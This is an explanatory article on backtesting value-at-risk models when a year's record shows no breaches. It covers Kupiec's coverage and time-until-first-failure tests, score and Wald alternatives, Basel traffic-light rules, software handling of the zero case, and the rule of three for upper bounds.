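# Backtesting rare-event risk forecasts when the model records no breaches

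## What is a value-at-risk forecast, and how is it backtested?

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a forecast of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. Banks compute it daily for the securities and derivatives they trade, and in 1998 banking supervisors began to use it to set the capital a bank must hold against trading losses. Backtesting compares past VaR forecasts with the profits and losses that followed. The comparison is awkward because losses rarely exceed the forecast. A year of trading may contain two or three days when they do, and some years contain none.

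Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, uses the example of a bank whose trading portfolio has a one-day 99% VaR of 10 million dollars. If the forecast is right, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than 10 million over the next day. VaR doesn't measure how far losses exceed that threshold, so a bank that loses 11 million on its worst days could report the same VaR as one that loses 200 million.

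VaR is a quantile of the forecast distribution of profit and loss, with the sign reversed so that losses are positive numbers. The distribution changes from day to day because the bank trades and market volatility varies. A year of VaR forecasts is therefore a series of about 250 different thresholds, one for each trading day.

### The breach record

A breach, also called an exception, violation, exceedance or hit, is a period whose loss exceeds the VaR forecast. The promised breach rate, $p$, is the probability of a breach implied by the forecast. It equals one minus the confidence level, so it is 1% for a 99% VaR. Five invented days from the bank's year show how breaches are recorded.

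| Day | VaR forecast (millions) | Result (millions) | Breach record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | gain of 3.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | loss of 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.1 | loss of 12.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 11.5 | loss of 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.3 | loss of 11.0 | 0 |

The last column is the breach record (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). It leaves out most of the information in the table. The bank made money on day 1 and came within 0.3 million of a breach on day 5, but both days are recorded as 0.

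If the VaR forecasts are correct, the record should behave like tosses of a heavily weighted coin: each day shows a breach with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier days. This is the null hypothesis, the assumption that a backtest tries to refute. It gives the probability of $x$ breaches in $T$ days by the binomial formula

$$P(x) = \binom{T}{x} p^x (1-p)^{T-x}.$$

With $T = 250$ and $p = 0.01$, the expected number of breaches is 2.5. In any one year, a correct model has an 8.1% chance of producing no breaches, a 20.5% chance of one, 25.7% of two, 21.5% of three, 13.4% of four, and 10.8% of five or more.

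### Coverage and independence

The null hypothesis has two parts. The first is coverage, which means that the true breach rate equals the forecast rate. The second is independence, which means that past breaches do not help to predict the next one. Christoffersen (1998) objected in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* that most of the literature tested only coverage.

A record of breaches can satisfy either coverage or independence without the other. Suppose the bank has ten breaches in 1,000 days, exactly the promised 1%, but they occur in five pairs on consecutive days. If breaches always come in pairs, another breach is certain on the day after the first of each pair, yet the bank still reports a VaR that losses should exceed with probability 1%. The VaR should have risen after the first loss, and Campbell gives paired breaches as an example of a model that responds too slowly to changing risk.

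Suppose instead that the bank computes its 90% VaR and reports it as a 99% VaR. The breaches may fall at random through the year, so independence holds, but there will be about 25 of them because the VaR is understated. Coverage also fails if the bank overstates its VaR. If the true breach rate is 0.1%, for example, breaches will still be independent, but the bank will see about one every four years.

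### Size, power and the likelihood ratio

A test is a rule for rejecting the null hypothesis. Its size is the probability that it rejects a correct model. Its power is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong in a specified way, so the same test may have high power against a breach rate of 5% and very little against 2%.

The simplest rule is to reject the model when the year's breaches reach a cut-off. The following figures come from the binomial probabilities in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards for banks.

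| Reject at | Size (true rate 1%) | Power if true rate is 2% | Power if true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more breaches | 24.2% | 73.8% | 94.3% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% |
| 6 or more | 4.1% | 38.4% | 76.3% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 23.6% | 62.5% |

None of the cut-offs in the table is satisfactory. A cut-off that rarely rejects a correct model also accepts most models with twice the promised breach rate. The gap between a 1% and a 3% breach rate makes a material difference to the VaR figure. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports its 97% VaR as a 99% VaR sets the figure about 20% too low, and Campbell puts the shortfall at 27% for a distribution with fatter tails.

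Power can be even lower when a model's error is more complex than a wrong breach rate. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) simulated returns with changing volatility and applied a coverage test of 5% size to several wrong models. One model estimated VaR from the sorted returns of the previous 500 days, and the test rejected it in 23.2% of simulations. Another tracked volatility with a moving average that gave recent returns more weight, and the test rejected it in 5.1% of simulations, about as often as it would have rejected the true model. Lopez attributes this second result to how closely the moving average followed the true volatility, so failing to reject that model was fairly harmless, and less serious than failing to reject the first.

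The cut-offs in the table are one-sided, so they detect only an excess of breaches. A two-sided test also rejects when there are too few, and must split its permitted rate of false rejections between the two ends. Many tests report a p-value instead of just pass or fail. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In a one-sided test for understated VaR, seven breaches give a p-value of 1.4%. In a one-sided test for overstated VaR, zero breaches, the lowest possible count, give a p-value of 8.1%.

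Many of the standard tests use a likelihood ratio to measure how extreme a record is. The likelihood of a record is the probability of getting exactly that record at a given breach rate. For five breaches in 250 days, the promised rate of 1% gives a likelihood of $0.01^5 \times 0.99^{245}$. The best-fitting rate, 5/250 or 2%, gives $0.02^5 \times 0.98^{245}$, which is about 2.7 times as large. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio, here 1.96. In large samples, the statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. Since 1.96 is below 3.84, a test of 5% size does not reject the bank's model. With seven breaches, the statistic is 5.50 and the test rejects the model.

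Kupiec (1995) based the standard coverage test on this statistic. The test is two-sided because the statistic grows when the observed breach rate is either above or below the expected rate. A "large sample" here needs many breaches as well as many days. Danielsson (2025), in *Backtesting And Stresstesting*, recommends at least ten breaches for reliable statistical analysis. For a 99% VaR, that means four years of data, and Danielsson would prefer more.

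### The traffic-light rule of 1996

Supervisors could not wait four years for each result, so the 1996 framework has them count breaches every quarter over the latest twelve months, about 250 trading days, and place the bank in one of three zones. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. Under the rules of the time, the minimum was a multiple of the bank's average VaR over the previous 60 days, and the multiple was three for a bank in the green zone.

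| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rule | Multiplier, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The yellow zone starts at the first count for which a correct model would produce that many breaches or fewer at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts where that probability reaches 99.99%. The size of the first penalty comes from a rough calculation. Five breaches in 250 days give an estimated breach rate of 2%. Under a normal distribution the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, and scaling the multiplier of three by that ratio gives roughly 3.4. A bank in the yellow zone could still argue that it had been unlucky, but it bore the burden of proof. In the red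 zone the increase was meant to be automatic.

The capital calculation used ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses one-day VaR. The Committee chose the shorter period because a bank's positions change a good deal in ten days, so a ten-day result is a poor test of a forecast for the portfolio held at the start.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledged that the backtest has low power, and chose three zones because no single cut-off kept the risks of rejecting an accurate model and accepting an inaccurate one both small. It saw only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone. Its own probabilities support that view for a true breach rate of 3%, which leaves a bank in the green zone in 12.8% of years, but not for a rate of 2%, which does so in 43.9% of years.

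The rule is a one-sided test of coverage. A bank with no breaches has the same multiplier as a bank with four, and a bank that overstates its VaR year after year stays in the green zone, although the higher VaR means it must hold more capital. The rule also ignores the timing of breaches. Four breaches on successive days leave the multiplier at three, while eight spread evenly over the year raise it to 3.75, although Campbell suggests that the four successive breaches may be the stronger sign of bad risk management.

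### Backtests under the current Basel rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later moved the 1996 rule into its consolidated rulebook almost unchanged, as its *Application guidance* of December 2019 shows. The larger revision took effect in January 2023, and capital for modelled trading risks now depends mainly on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases. The capital requirements chapter of the Committee's *Internal models approach* sets that share at 2.5% and requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of stress. The multiplier applied to expected shortfall, however, still depends on a backtest of the ordinary one-day 99% VaR, which the bank computes from current data.

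The zones for the bank as a whole have not changed. The base multiplier fell from three to 1.5, but ten breaches still raise it by a third. The backtesting chapter, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, requires a bank to compare each VaR forecast with both its actual profit or loss and the hypothetical profit or loss it would have had if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged. The bank counts breaches separately for each and uses the larger total. A day on which it cannot produce the VaR or the result also counts as a breach. The bank must document and explain every breach, so it has nothing to explain under this rule in a year without any.

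Each trading desk has its own backtest, at both 97.5% and 99% confidence. If a desk has more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in twelve months, or more than 30 of its 97.5% VaR, the bank must calculate capital for that desk by the supervisors' standard formula instead of its own model. These limits are lenient, since a correct model would average 2.5 breaches at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%. A desk whose true breach rate is 5%, five times the promised rate, would pass the 99% limit in 51.8% of years, according to the probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Desks must also pass a test that compares the daily profits and losses in the risk model with the hypothetical ones. That test uses all 250 days, with or without breaches, but it checks whether the model values the positions properly, not whether the VaR is high enough.

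Banks use a one-year VaR at 99.9% confidence to measure the risk that issuers of bonds and shares will default. A correct model would show one breach in a thousand years on average, so the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accepts that standard backtesting cannot robustly validate such a model and has banks rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios.

### A year without breaches

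Suppose the bank with the 10 million VaR has no breaches in 250 days. It is in the green zone, and the backtest gives the supervisor no reason to act, but the same record could have four explanations. The model may be correct, since a correct model has a year without breaches about one time in twelve. The VaR may be overstated. At a true breach rate of 0.1%, 78% of years have no breaches. The market may also have been quiet. A model whose volatility estimate comes from a rougher period will set VaR too high for a calm year, and may later set it too low once the calm has lasted long enough to fill its data. Finally, the bank may have been lucky. Even with a true breach rate of 2%, double the stated rate, it has a 0.6% chance of a year without breaches. That is unlikely for any one bank in any one year, but less so across many banks and years.

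## What does Kupiec's test report when there are no breaches?

Kupiec's coverage test rejects a 99% VaR model that has no breaches in 250 trading days. A correct model produces such a year about one time in twelve, so the test rejects correct models more often than its nominal size of 5%. Some software returns an error value instead of the rejection, because the usual formula contains the logarithm of zero.

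In *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, Kupiec (1995) proposed two tests. The better-known one, which practitioners call the proportion-of-failures (POF) test, uses the number of breaches in a fixed period. The other uses the time until the first breach.

### The statistic at zero breaches

If breaches are independent and occur at a rate $\pi$, the likelihood of a record with $x$ breaches in $T$ days is

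$$L(\pi) = \pi^x (1-\pi)^{T-x}.$$

The best-fitting rate is $x/T$, so the likelihood-ratio statistic behind the POF test is

$$LR = 2\left[x \ln\frac{x/T}{p} + (T-x)\ln\frac{1-x/T}{1-p}\right].$$

The critical value of 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which the statistic follows closely only when the expected number of breaches is large.

With no breaches, the first term becomes zero times the logarithm of zero. A computer can't evaluate that, and Campbell describes the test as undefined in this case. The problem lies in how the formula is written, though, since the quantity itself has a perfectly good value. As $x$ falls towards zero, $x \ln x$ falls towards zero as well: it is −0.23 at $x = 0.1$ and −0.007 at $x = 0.001$. The first term therefore vanishes, and Kaszyński, Kamiński and Pankratz (2020), in *Assessment of the size of VaR backtests for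 small samples*, give the limit that remains:

$$LR(0) = -2T\ln(1-p).$$

The same result can be derived without taking a limit. The best-fitting breach rate is zero, and at that rate a record without breaches is certain, so its likelihood is 1. At the promised rate of 1%, its likelihood is $0.99^{250}$, or 0.081. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of 1/0.081, which is 5.03.

When there are no breaches, Kupiec's statistic is just a rescaled version of the probability that a correct model has none, so it is easy to check whether the test gives a sensible result.

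### A 5% test with an actual size of 9.5%

The value of 5.03 is above 3.84, so the test rejects. The statistic is 1.18 at one breach, 3.56 at six and 5.50 at seven, so the bank passes with one to six breaches and fails with none or with seven or more.

*Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* (Nieppola, 2009) tabulates the probabilities needed to find the test's actual size, which is its chance of rejecting a correct model. A correct model has an 8.11% chance of no breaches and a 98.63% chance of six or fewer, which leaves 1.37% for seven or more. The test rejects the model in both the no-breach and the seven-or-more cases, so the total chance of a false rejection is about 9.5%, and records with no breaches account for 86% of that.

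The error comes from the chi-squared approximation, which assigns a p-value of 2.5% to a statistic of 5.03, although the event that produces this statistic has a probability of 8.1%. With zero breaches, the statistic exceeds 3.84 whenever $(1-p)^T$ is below $e^{-3.84/2}$, which is 14.7%. A nominal 5% test can therefore reject a model on an outcome that a correct model would produce one time in seven. For a 99% VaR, a model with no breaches passes after 191 days but is rejected after 192. Exact and simulated p-values avoid the approximation.

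The result also depends on the nominal size. At 1% the critical value is 6.63, so a model with no breaches in a year passes, and the test rejects only at eight or more. Its actual size is then 0.4% rather than 1%. Because the breach count has only a handful of likely values, few actual sizes are possible, and neither 5% nor 1% is among them here.

Kaszyński and colleagues measured this problem over the whole range of possible sizes. They simulated 10,000 breach records from a correct model and compared how often the POF test rejected with how often it should have. For a 99% VaR, the two rates differed by an average of eight percentage points with 250 days of data and four points with 1,000 days. They found no consistent tendency to reject too often or too rarely, and judged the size problems small compared with those of other tests. However, these averages include sizes such as 40% or 70%,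 which nobody uses in practice, and there is more reason for concern at the conventional 5%.

Dodson (2021), in the teaching material *Quantitative Risk Management Case for Week 7*, calls "what to do about the zero" the main issue in choosing which breach counts to reject. If the test rejects when there are no breaches, the probability of that outcome adds to the size of the test, so the designer needs enough data to make it small. With 100 observations it would be 37%, and Dodson regards 400 as the fewest one should consider for a 5% test.

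Accepting zero breaches also has a drawback. With one year of data, zero is the only result on which the POF test can reject an overstated VaR. If the true breach rate is 0.1%, the test rejects in 78% of years when zero counts as a rejection, and practically never when it doesn't. At a true rate of 0.5%, the test rejects in 29% of years when zero counts, and still practically never when it doesn't.

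Whether a year without breaches counts as a rejection hardly affects the test's ability to detect understated VaR. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that a year of data gives a 65% chance of detecting a model whose true breach rate is 3%, and that two years raise this to roughly 90%. A model with that breach rate goes a year without breaches only 0.05% of the time.

Kupiec's own table of acceptable counts, which Nieppola reproduces, treats zero differently from the formula's limit. For a 99% VaR and a test of 5% size, it lists these ranges:

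| Days in the record | Counts Kupiec accepts | Statistic at zero | Zero in Kupiec's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | fewer than 7 | 5.13 | accepted |
| 510 | 2 to 10 | 10.25 | rejected |
| 1,000 | 5 to 16 | 20.10 | rejected |

The table's accepted ranges for 510 and 1,000 days match the likelihood ratio exactly. At 255 days the upper end also matches, but the table accepts zero breaches without explanation, although the statistic's limit there is well above 3.84. Kupiec may have left zero in because the formula has no literal value at that point. Accepting zero makes the one-year test a one-sided test for too many breaches, with an actual size of about 1.5%. After a year without breaches, a bank therefore passes if it uses the table but fails if it puts the limit into the formula.

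Failing Kupiec's test with no breaches would suggest that the VaR is too high, so it would give a supervisor no reason to ask for more capital.

### Likelihood-ratio, score and Wald statistics

Two other standard tests compare the observed breach rate with the forecast rate. They agree with the likelihood ratio test in large samples, but all three give different results when there are no breaches.

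The score statistic, or Lagrange multiplier statistic, divides the squared gap between actual and expected breaches by the variance that the count would have if the model were correct:

$$S = \frac{(x-Tp)^2}{Tp(1-p)}.$$

The Wald statistic divides the same squared gap by a variance estimated from the record itself, with $\hat p = x/T$:

$$W = \frac{(x-Tp)^2}{T\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

In a year with no breaches, the squared gap between observed and expected breaches is $2.5^2$, or 6.25. The score statistic divides this by the variance under a correct model, 2.475, which gives 2.53, so the test does not reject. The Wald statistic divides by the estimated variance instead, which is zero because a record with no breaches shows no variation, so the statistic is undefined.

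| Breaches in 250 days | Probability if the model is correct | Likelihood ratio | Score | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | **5.03** | 2.53 | undefined |
| 1 | 20.5% | 1.18 | 0.91 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1.96 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 3.56 | **4.95** | 2.09 |
| 7 | 1.0% | **5.50** | **8.18** | 2.98 |
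| 8 | 0.3% | **7.73** | **12.22** | **3.91** |

Bold figures exceed 3.84. The actual size is 9.5% for the likelihood ratio test and 4.1% for the score test. The Wald test's actual size is 0.4% if an undefined result counts as a pass and 8.5% if it counts as a rejection.

The likelihood ratio, score and Wald statistics disagree because of the shape of the likelihood. When there are no breaches, the log-likelihood is $250\ln(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the breach rate. It is highest at a rate of zero and falls in almost a straight line as the rate rises. The likelihood ratio measures how far it falls between zero and 1%. The score statistic uses the slope at 1%, and the Wald statistic uses the distance between zero and 1% in units of an estimated standard error. The three statistics would agree if the curve were a parabola with its peak well inside the range of possible rates, and it is close to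 a parabola when there are many breaches. But when there are none, the peak is at the edge of the range and the estimated standard error is zero.

The score statistic depends only on the distance from the expected count of 2.5, so it is the same for zero and five breaches. The likelihood ratio also reflects the skew in the distribution of counts, and is much higher for zero than for five. Comparing that higher value with the chi-squared cut-off produces the excessive size.

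At a nominal 5%, the score test has better size than the likelihood ratio test for one year of data. It also has more power against understated VaR, since it rejects at six breaches and the likelihood ratio test needs seven. But it rejects more correct models for having too many breaches, and it has no power against overstated VaR until a record contains 381 days without a breach. A supervisor mainly concerned about understated risk would probably accept these drawbacks. A bank that suspects its VaR is too high cannot use the score test to check this after one year, and a rejection from the likelihood ratio test would be unreliable.

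Campbell recommends a coverage test that remains well defined when there are no breaches, and gives the formula for one. It is the signed square root of the score statistic above, and it equals −1.59 for a year with no breaches. The formula works at zero because it uses the variance under the null hypothesis. Campbell calls this the Wald variant of Kupiec's test, and Kaszyński and colleagues also use Wald's name for it. The name can cause trouble, because someone who looks up a Wald test in a statistics textbook could easily find the version that divides by zero.

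Małecka (2017), in *Testing VaR Under Basel III with Application to No-Failure Setting*, compared all three approaches for records without breaches. Only the score version could be applied directly to records with any number of breaches, and Małecka also found possible gains in power from the alternatives to the likelihood ratio. As the figures above show, in the simple coverage test with a year of data and a nominal size of 5%, such a gain can come from records with six breaches, which the score test rejects. It can't come from the empty record, because the score test accepts it, and being able to compute the statistic doesn't make that record more informative.

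### Waiting for the first breach

Kupiec's other test, known as the time-until-first-failure or TUFF test, seems better suited to a model with few breaches because it needs only one. Let $v$ be the day of the first breach. A correct model has its first breach on day $v$ with probability $p(1-p)^{v-1}$: it must get through $v-1$ days without one and then have one. The best-fitting breach rate is $1/v$, and the test statistic is

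$$LR_{TUFF} = -2\ln\frac{p(1-p)^{v-1}}{(1/v)(1-1/v)^{v-1}}.$$

For a 99% VaR, Kupiec's time-until-first-failure test accepts any first breach from day 7 to day 438 at the 5% significance level. An earlier first breach is evidence that the model understates VaR, and a later one is evidence that it overstates VaR. Nieppola uses a first breach on day 7 to illustrate how weak the test is. If the true breach rate is 3%, the first breach comes within six days only 16.7% of the time, so the test misses the error more than 80% of the time.

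After 250 days without a breach, we know only that $v$ is greater than 250. Statisticians call such an observation censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. The test will accept the model if the first breach comes between day 251 and day 438 and reject it if the breach comes later, so at day 250 its result is still undetermined.

Putting 251 into the TUFF formula as a shortcut assumes a breach on day 251 that was not observed. The model passes with a statistic of 1.19, which is identical to the POF statistic for one breach in 251 days.

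The correct way to handle censoring is to use the probability that the first breach comes after day 250, since that is what the bank has observed. This probability is $(1-p)^{250}$, which is also the likelihood of an empty record in the POF test. The best-fitting breach rate is again zero, so the statistic is again 5.03. With censoring included, Kupiec's two tests are therefore identical on an empty record, and the approximation at 5% is equally poor for both.

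The MATLAB function for the TUFF test is more cautious. If there has been no breach, it checks whether a breach on the next day would already be late enough to reject the model. If so, it rejects the model, because any later breach would also lead to rejection. For a 99% VaR, this happens after 438 days without a breach, a run that a correct model has a 1.2% chance of producing. Before then, the function accepts the model and returns NaN ("not a number") for the statistic and p-value. An automated report that shows only the accept-or-reject column would therefore display an undecided test as a pass.

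Simulation can also complete the record. Kaszyński and colleagues show that when the end of the record cuts off an interval, adding a random waiting time drawn from a correct model's distribution restores the distribution the interval would have had without the cut-off. This is useful for studying a test over thousands of simulated records, but awkward for judging a single bank, because the random draw contains no information about the bank's VaR. An empty year would still pass or fail depending on whether the draw exceeded 188 days, which it would do 15% of the time.

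In the same simulations, the TUFF test had one of the most accurate sizes of the tests examined. It can come closer to its nominal size because the day of the first breach can take hundreds of values, whereas the number of breaches in a year usually takes fewer than ten. The test still has low power, and Kaszyński and colleagues recommend it mainly as a preliminary check or when data are too scarce for a better test.

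### What software returns

A program that applies the POF formula as written fails when there are no breaches. The R code in *Test Backtesting*, an online notebook that accompanies Danielsson's textbook *Financial Risk Forecasting*, multiplies the number of breaches by the logarithm of the breach rate. With no breaches, R multiplies zero by minus infinity and returns NaN, so the p-value is also NaN and the code produces a missing value instead of "REJECT" or "PASS". The problem doesn't arise in the notebook's example because every model in it has at least 87 breaches over 6,938 days.

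An attempt to fix this case in rugarch, a widely used R package for volatility models, led to wrong results when there were breaches. In December 2013 a user posted a result with 489 expected breaches and 2,807 actual ones, for which the package gave a test statistic of 0 and a p-value of 1, as if the model were perfect. The package's developer, Alexios (2013), explained in *RUGARCH VaRTest problem and a Question wrt UGARCHFIT* that an earlier change meant to avoid the logarithm of zero had caused the error, and promised to restore the NaN. The NaN was also a fault, but a much safer one, because users could at least see that something was wrong.

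The output kept varying between versions. In April 2014 another user, philippe (2014), in *Independence test rugarch package*, got minus infinity from the coverage test and traced it to the logarithm of zero. The user then installed a newer build and told Alexios that the test gave values where it had previously returned NaN. A bank comparing backtests from different years should therefore check which version produced each result.

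The test can also return NaN when there were breaches. In *VaRTest in rugarch package version 1.4.9 returns NaN*, a later mailing-list thread, the developer attributed the error to underflow in large datasets. The likelihood of a long record is a product of thousands of probabilities, and it can become so small that the computer stores it as zero before taking its logarithm. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead avoids this. The developer recommended a successor package, tstests, which fixes the problem.

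MATLAB's documentation does not make clear how its POF test handles zero breaches. MathWorks' *Overview of VaR Backtesting* gives the standard formula without a rule for that case. A newer function, introduced in release R2025b, takes the number of breaches directly, but its documentation describes that number as a positive integer, which strictly excludes zero. A user can check by entering 0 breaches in 250 days at a rate of 1%, for which a program that uses the formula's limit at zero breaches will return 5.03.

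Kaszyński and colleagues complain that even papers that introduce new backtests often fail to specify what happens when there are no breaches, and they published a software library that handles this case explicitly. The omission can change research conclusions as well as one bank's result. Małecka (2021), in *Industry Standard and Econometric Standard*, simulated 10,000 records from a correct model and found that Kupiec's POF test, at a nominal 5% level, rejected only 1.5% of the time for a 99% VaR and 250 days. The square-root form of the score test rejected 4.4% of the time, and Małecka preferred it partly for that reason.

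The 1.5% figure is close to the 1.4% probability of seven or more breaches and far from the 9.5% that results when zero breaches also counts as a rejection. The simulation therefore can't have counted records with no breaches as rejections, although the statistic's limit at zero is large enough to reject the model. The score test is closer to the nominal 5% either way, but the treatment of zero determines whether Kupiec's test appears to reject correct models too rarely or nearly twice as often as it should.

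## How much does a record without breaches prove?

A year without breaches is good evidence that a 99% VaR was not badly understated during that year. It is weaker evidence that the VaR was overstated, and it gives very little information about how the model will perform in a crisis. To see why, start with the chance of an empty record. If the true breach rate is $q$ and the days are independent, the probability of no breaches in $T$ days is

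$$P(0) = (1-q)^T.$$

The formula gives the chance that a correct model has no breaches when $q$ equals the forecast breach rate $p$, and the chance that a wrong model has none when $q$ is any other rate.

| True breach rate | 60 days | 250 days | 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.2% | 77.9% | 60.6% |
| 0.5% | 74.0% | 28.6% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 54.7% | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 29.8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
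| 3% | 16.1% | 0.05% | under 0.0001% |

Each figure is close to $e^{-qT}$, so it depends almost entirely on $qT$, the expected number of breaches. When $qT$ is one, the chance of no breaches is about 37%, whether the record has 100 days at a rate of 1% or 1,000 days at 0.1%. A quarter without breaches therefore provides almost no evidence about a 99% VaR, since it happens more than half the time when the model is correct and almost a third of the time when the true breach rate is double the forecast 1%.

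Whether VaR is overstated and whether it is understated are separate questions. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, points out that regulators evaluate models to make sure that banks have enough capital, an aim that a bank's own evaluation may not share. Regulators therefore worry mainly about understated VaR. A bank also has a reason to look for overstated VaR, because it ties up capital.

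### Is the VaR overstated?

An exact test takes its probabilities from the binomial formula instead of the chi-squared approximation, so its actual size never exceeds the nominal one. A one-sided exact test for overstated VaR rejects the model if a correct model would have so few breaches at most 5% of the time. Since no count is lower than zero, the test cannot reject anything until $(1-p)^T$ has fallen to 5%. That requires

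$$T \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| VaR level | Promised breach rate | Shortest empty record that the test rejects | In years of 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 119 days | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 days | 1.2 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 598 days | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 days | 12.0 |

With any shorter record, the test has no power, even against a VaR so high that no loss could exceed it. The supervisors' 250-day window is 49 days too short for a 99% VaR, so a bank can't use that window alone to show at the 5% level that its VaR is too high. Kupiec's test rejects after only 192 days without a breach, but only because its actual size exceeds its nominal size. A two-sided exact test that allows 2.5% in each tail needs 368 days. For the one-year 99.9% VaR that banks use for default risk, the 2,995 periods in the last row would be 2,995 years.

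Even at the minimum length of 299 days, the test misses many overstated VaRs. A 99% VaR with a true breach rate of 0.5%, half the promised rate, has only a 22% chance of recording no breaches in that time. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A single breach raises the minimum to 473 days, so a bank that has waited more than a year for a result may have to wait most of another year.

These minimum lengths apply only if the analyst chose the start of the record in advance. They don't apply to a count that starts the day after the last breach, because long gaps between breaches are common. Over 1,000 days, a correct 99% VaR has a 37% chance of at least one run of 299 or more days without a breach. An analyst who applies the 5% test to the longest gap in such a record would therefore reject more than a third of correct models.

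Statisticians can make a test work below the minimum length by adding a random draw. A correct 99% VaR has an 8.1% chance of an empty year, so a test that rejected after every empty year would have a size of 8.1%. If it rejects after only 61.7% of them, chosen at random, its size is exactly 5%. Its power is then 61.7% of the chance of an empty year:

| True breach rate | Chance of an empty year | Power of the randomised test |
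|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 48.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 61.7% |

No bank would want its capital to depend on such a draw, since two banks with identical records could get opposite results. The figures are still useful as upper limits, because when breaches are independent and their rate is constant, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test of 5% size has more power on the same breach record. One year of data therefore gives at best an 18% chance of detecting a 99% VaR that losses exceed only half as often as promised. For a 99.9% VaR, the randomised test can reject after only 6.4% of empty years, so its power never exceeds 6.4%, barely more than its 5% size.

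### Is the VaR understated?

An absence of breaches is never evidence that VaR is understated, so a one-sided test for understatement always accepts an empty record. It is more useful to ask how high the breach rate could be without making the empty record implausible. Setting the probability of the record to 5% and solving for the rate gives a 95% upper bound:

$$q_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

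The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At any breach rate above $q_U$, a record with no breaches would occur less than 5% of the time.

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it is better known in medicine than in finance. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, an article about studies in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without serious complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.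 The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper bound of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

The more familiar confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails here for the same reason as the Wald test. With no breaches, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a 1997 article in a journal of emergency medicine, warns that the common approximate methods cannot be applied in this case and notes that researchers often leave the interval out.

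After 250 days without a breach, the exact 95% upper bound on the daily breach probability is 1.19%. Some software gives 1.46% because it computes a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% error probability for the upper bound.

The bound of 1.19% is more reassuring when the promised breach rate is higher. For a 99% VaR, the bound is only a fifth above the promised rate, so a supervisor can be fairly confident that the VaR was not seriously understated during the year. For a 99.5% VaR, the bound is 2.4 times the promised rate, and for a 99.9% VaR it is about twelve times. A bank with a 99.9% VaR and a true breach rate ten times the promised one would still have an 8.1% chance of a year without breaches.

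Hanley and Lippman-Hand's own example has almost the same numbers as the 99.9% VaR. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell it in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see in a medical scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and none of them reacts. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions, so the trial gives hardly any reason to think the new agent is safer.

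For a 99% VaR, the bound drops below 1% on day 299, the same day the exact test first rejects the VaR as overstated. A record without breaches therefore never confirms that the VaR is right, because breach rates somewhat above 1% remain plausible through day 298, so the VaR could still be understated, and after that even the promised 1% is implausibly high.

### The bound is not an estimate

Neither the upper bound nor the observed rate of zero is a good single estimate of the breach rate. A supervisor who used the upper bound to be cautious would estimate a breach rate of 1.19% for every bank with no breaches in a year, and would conclude that all of them understate their 99% VaR. An estimate of zero would imply that a breach is impossible.

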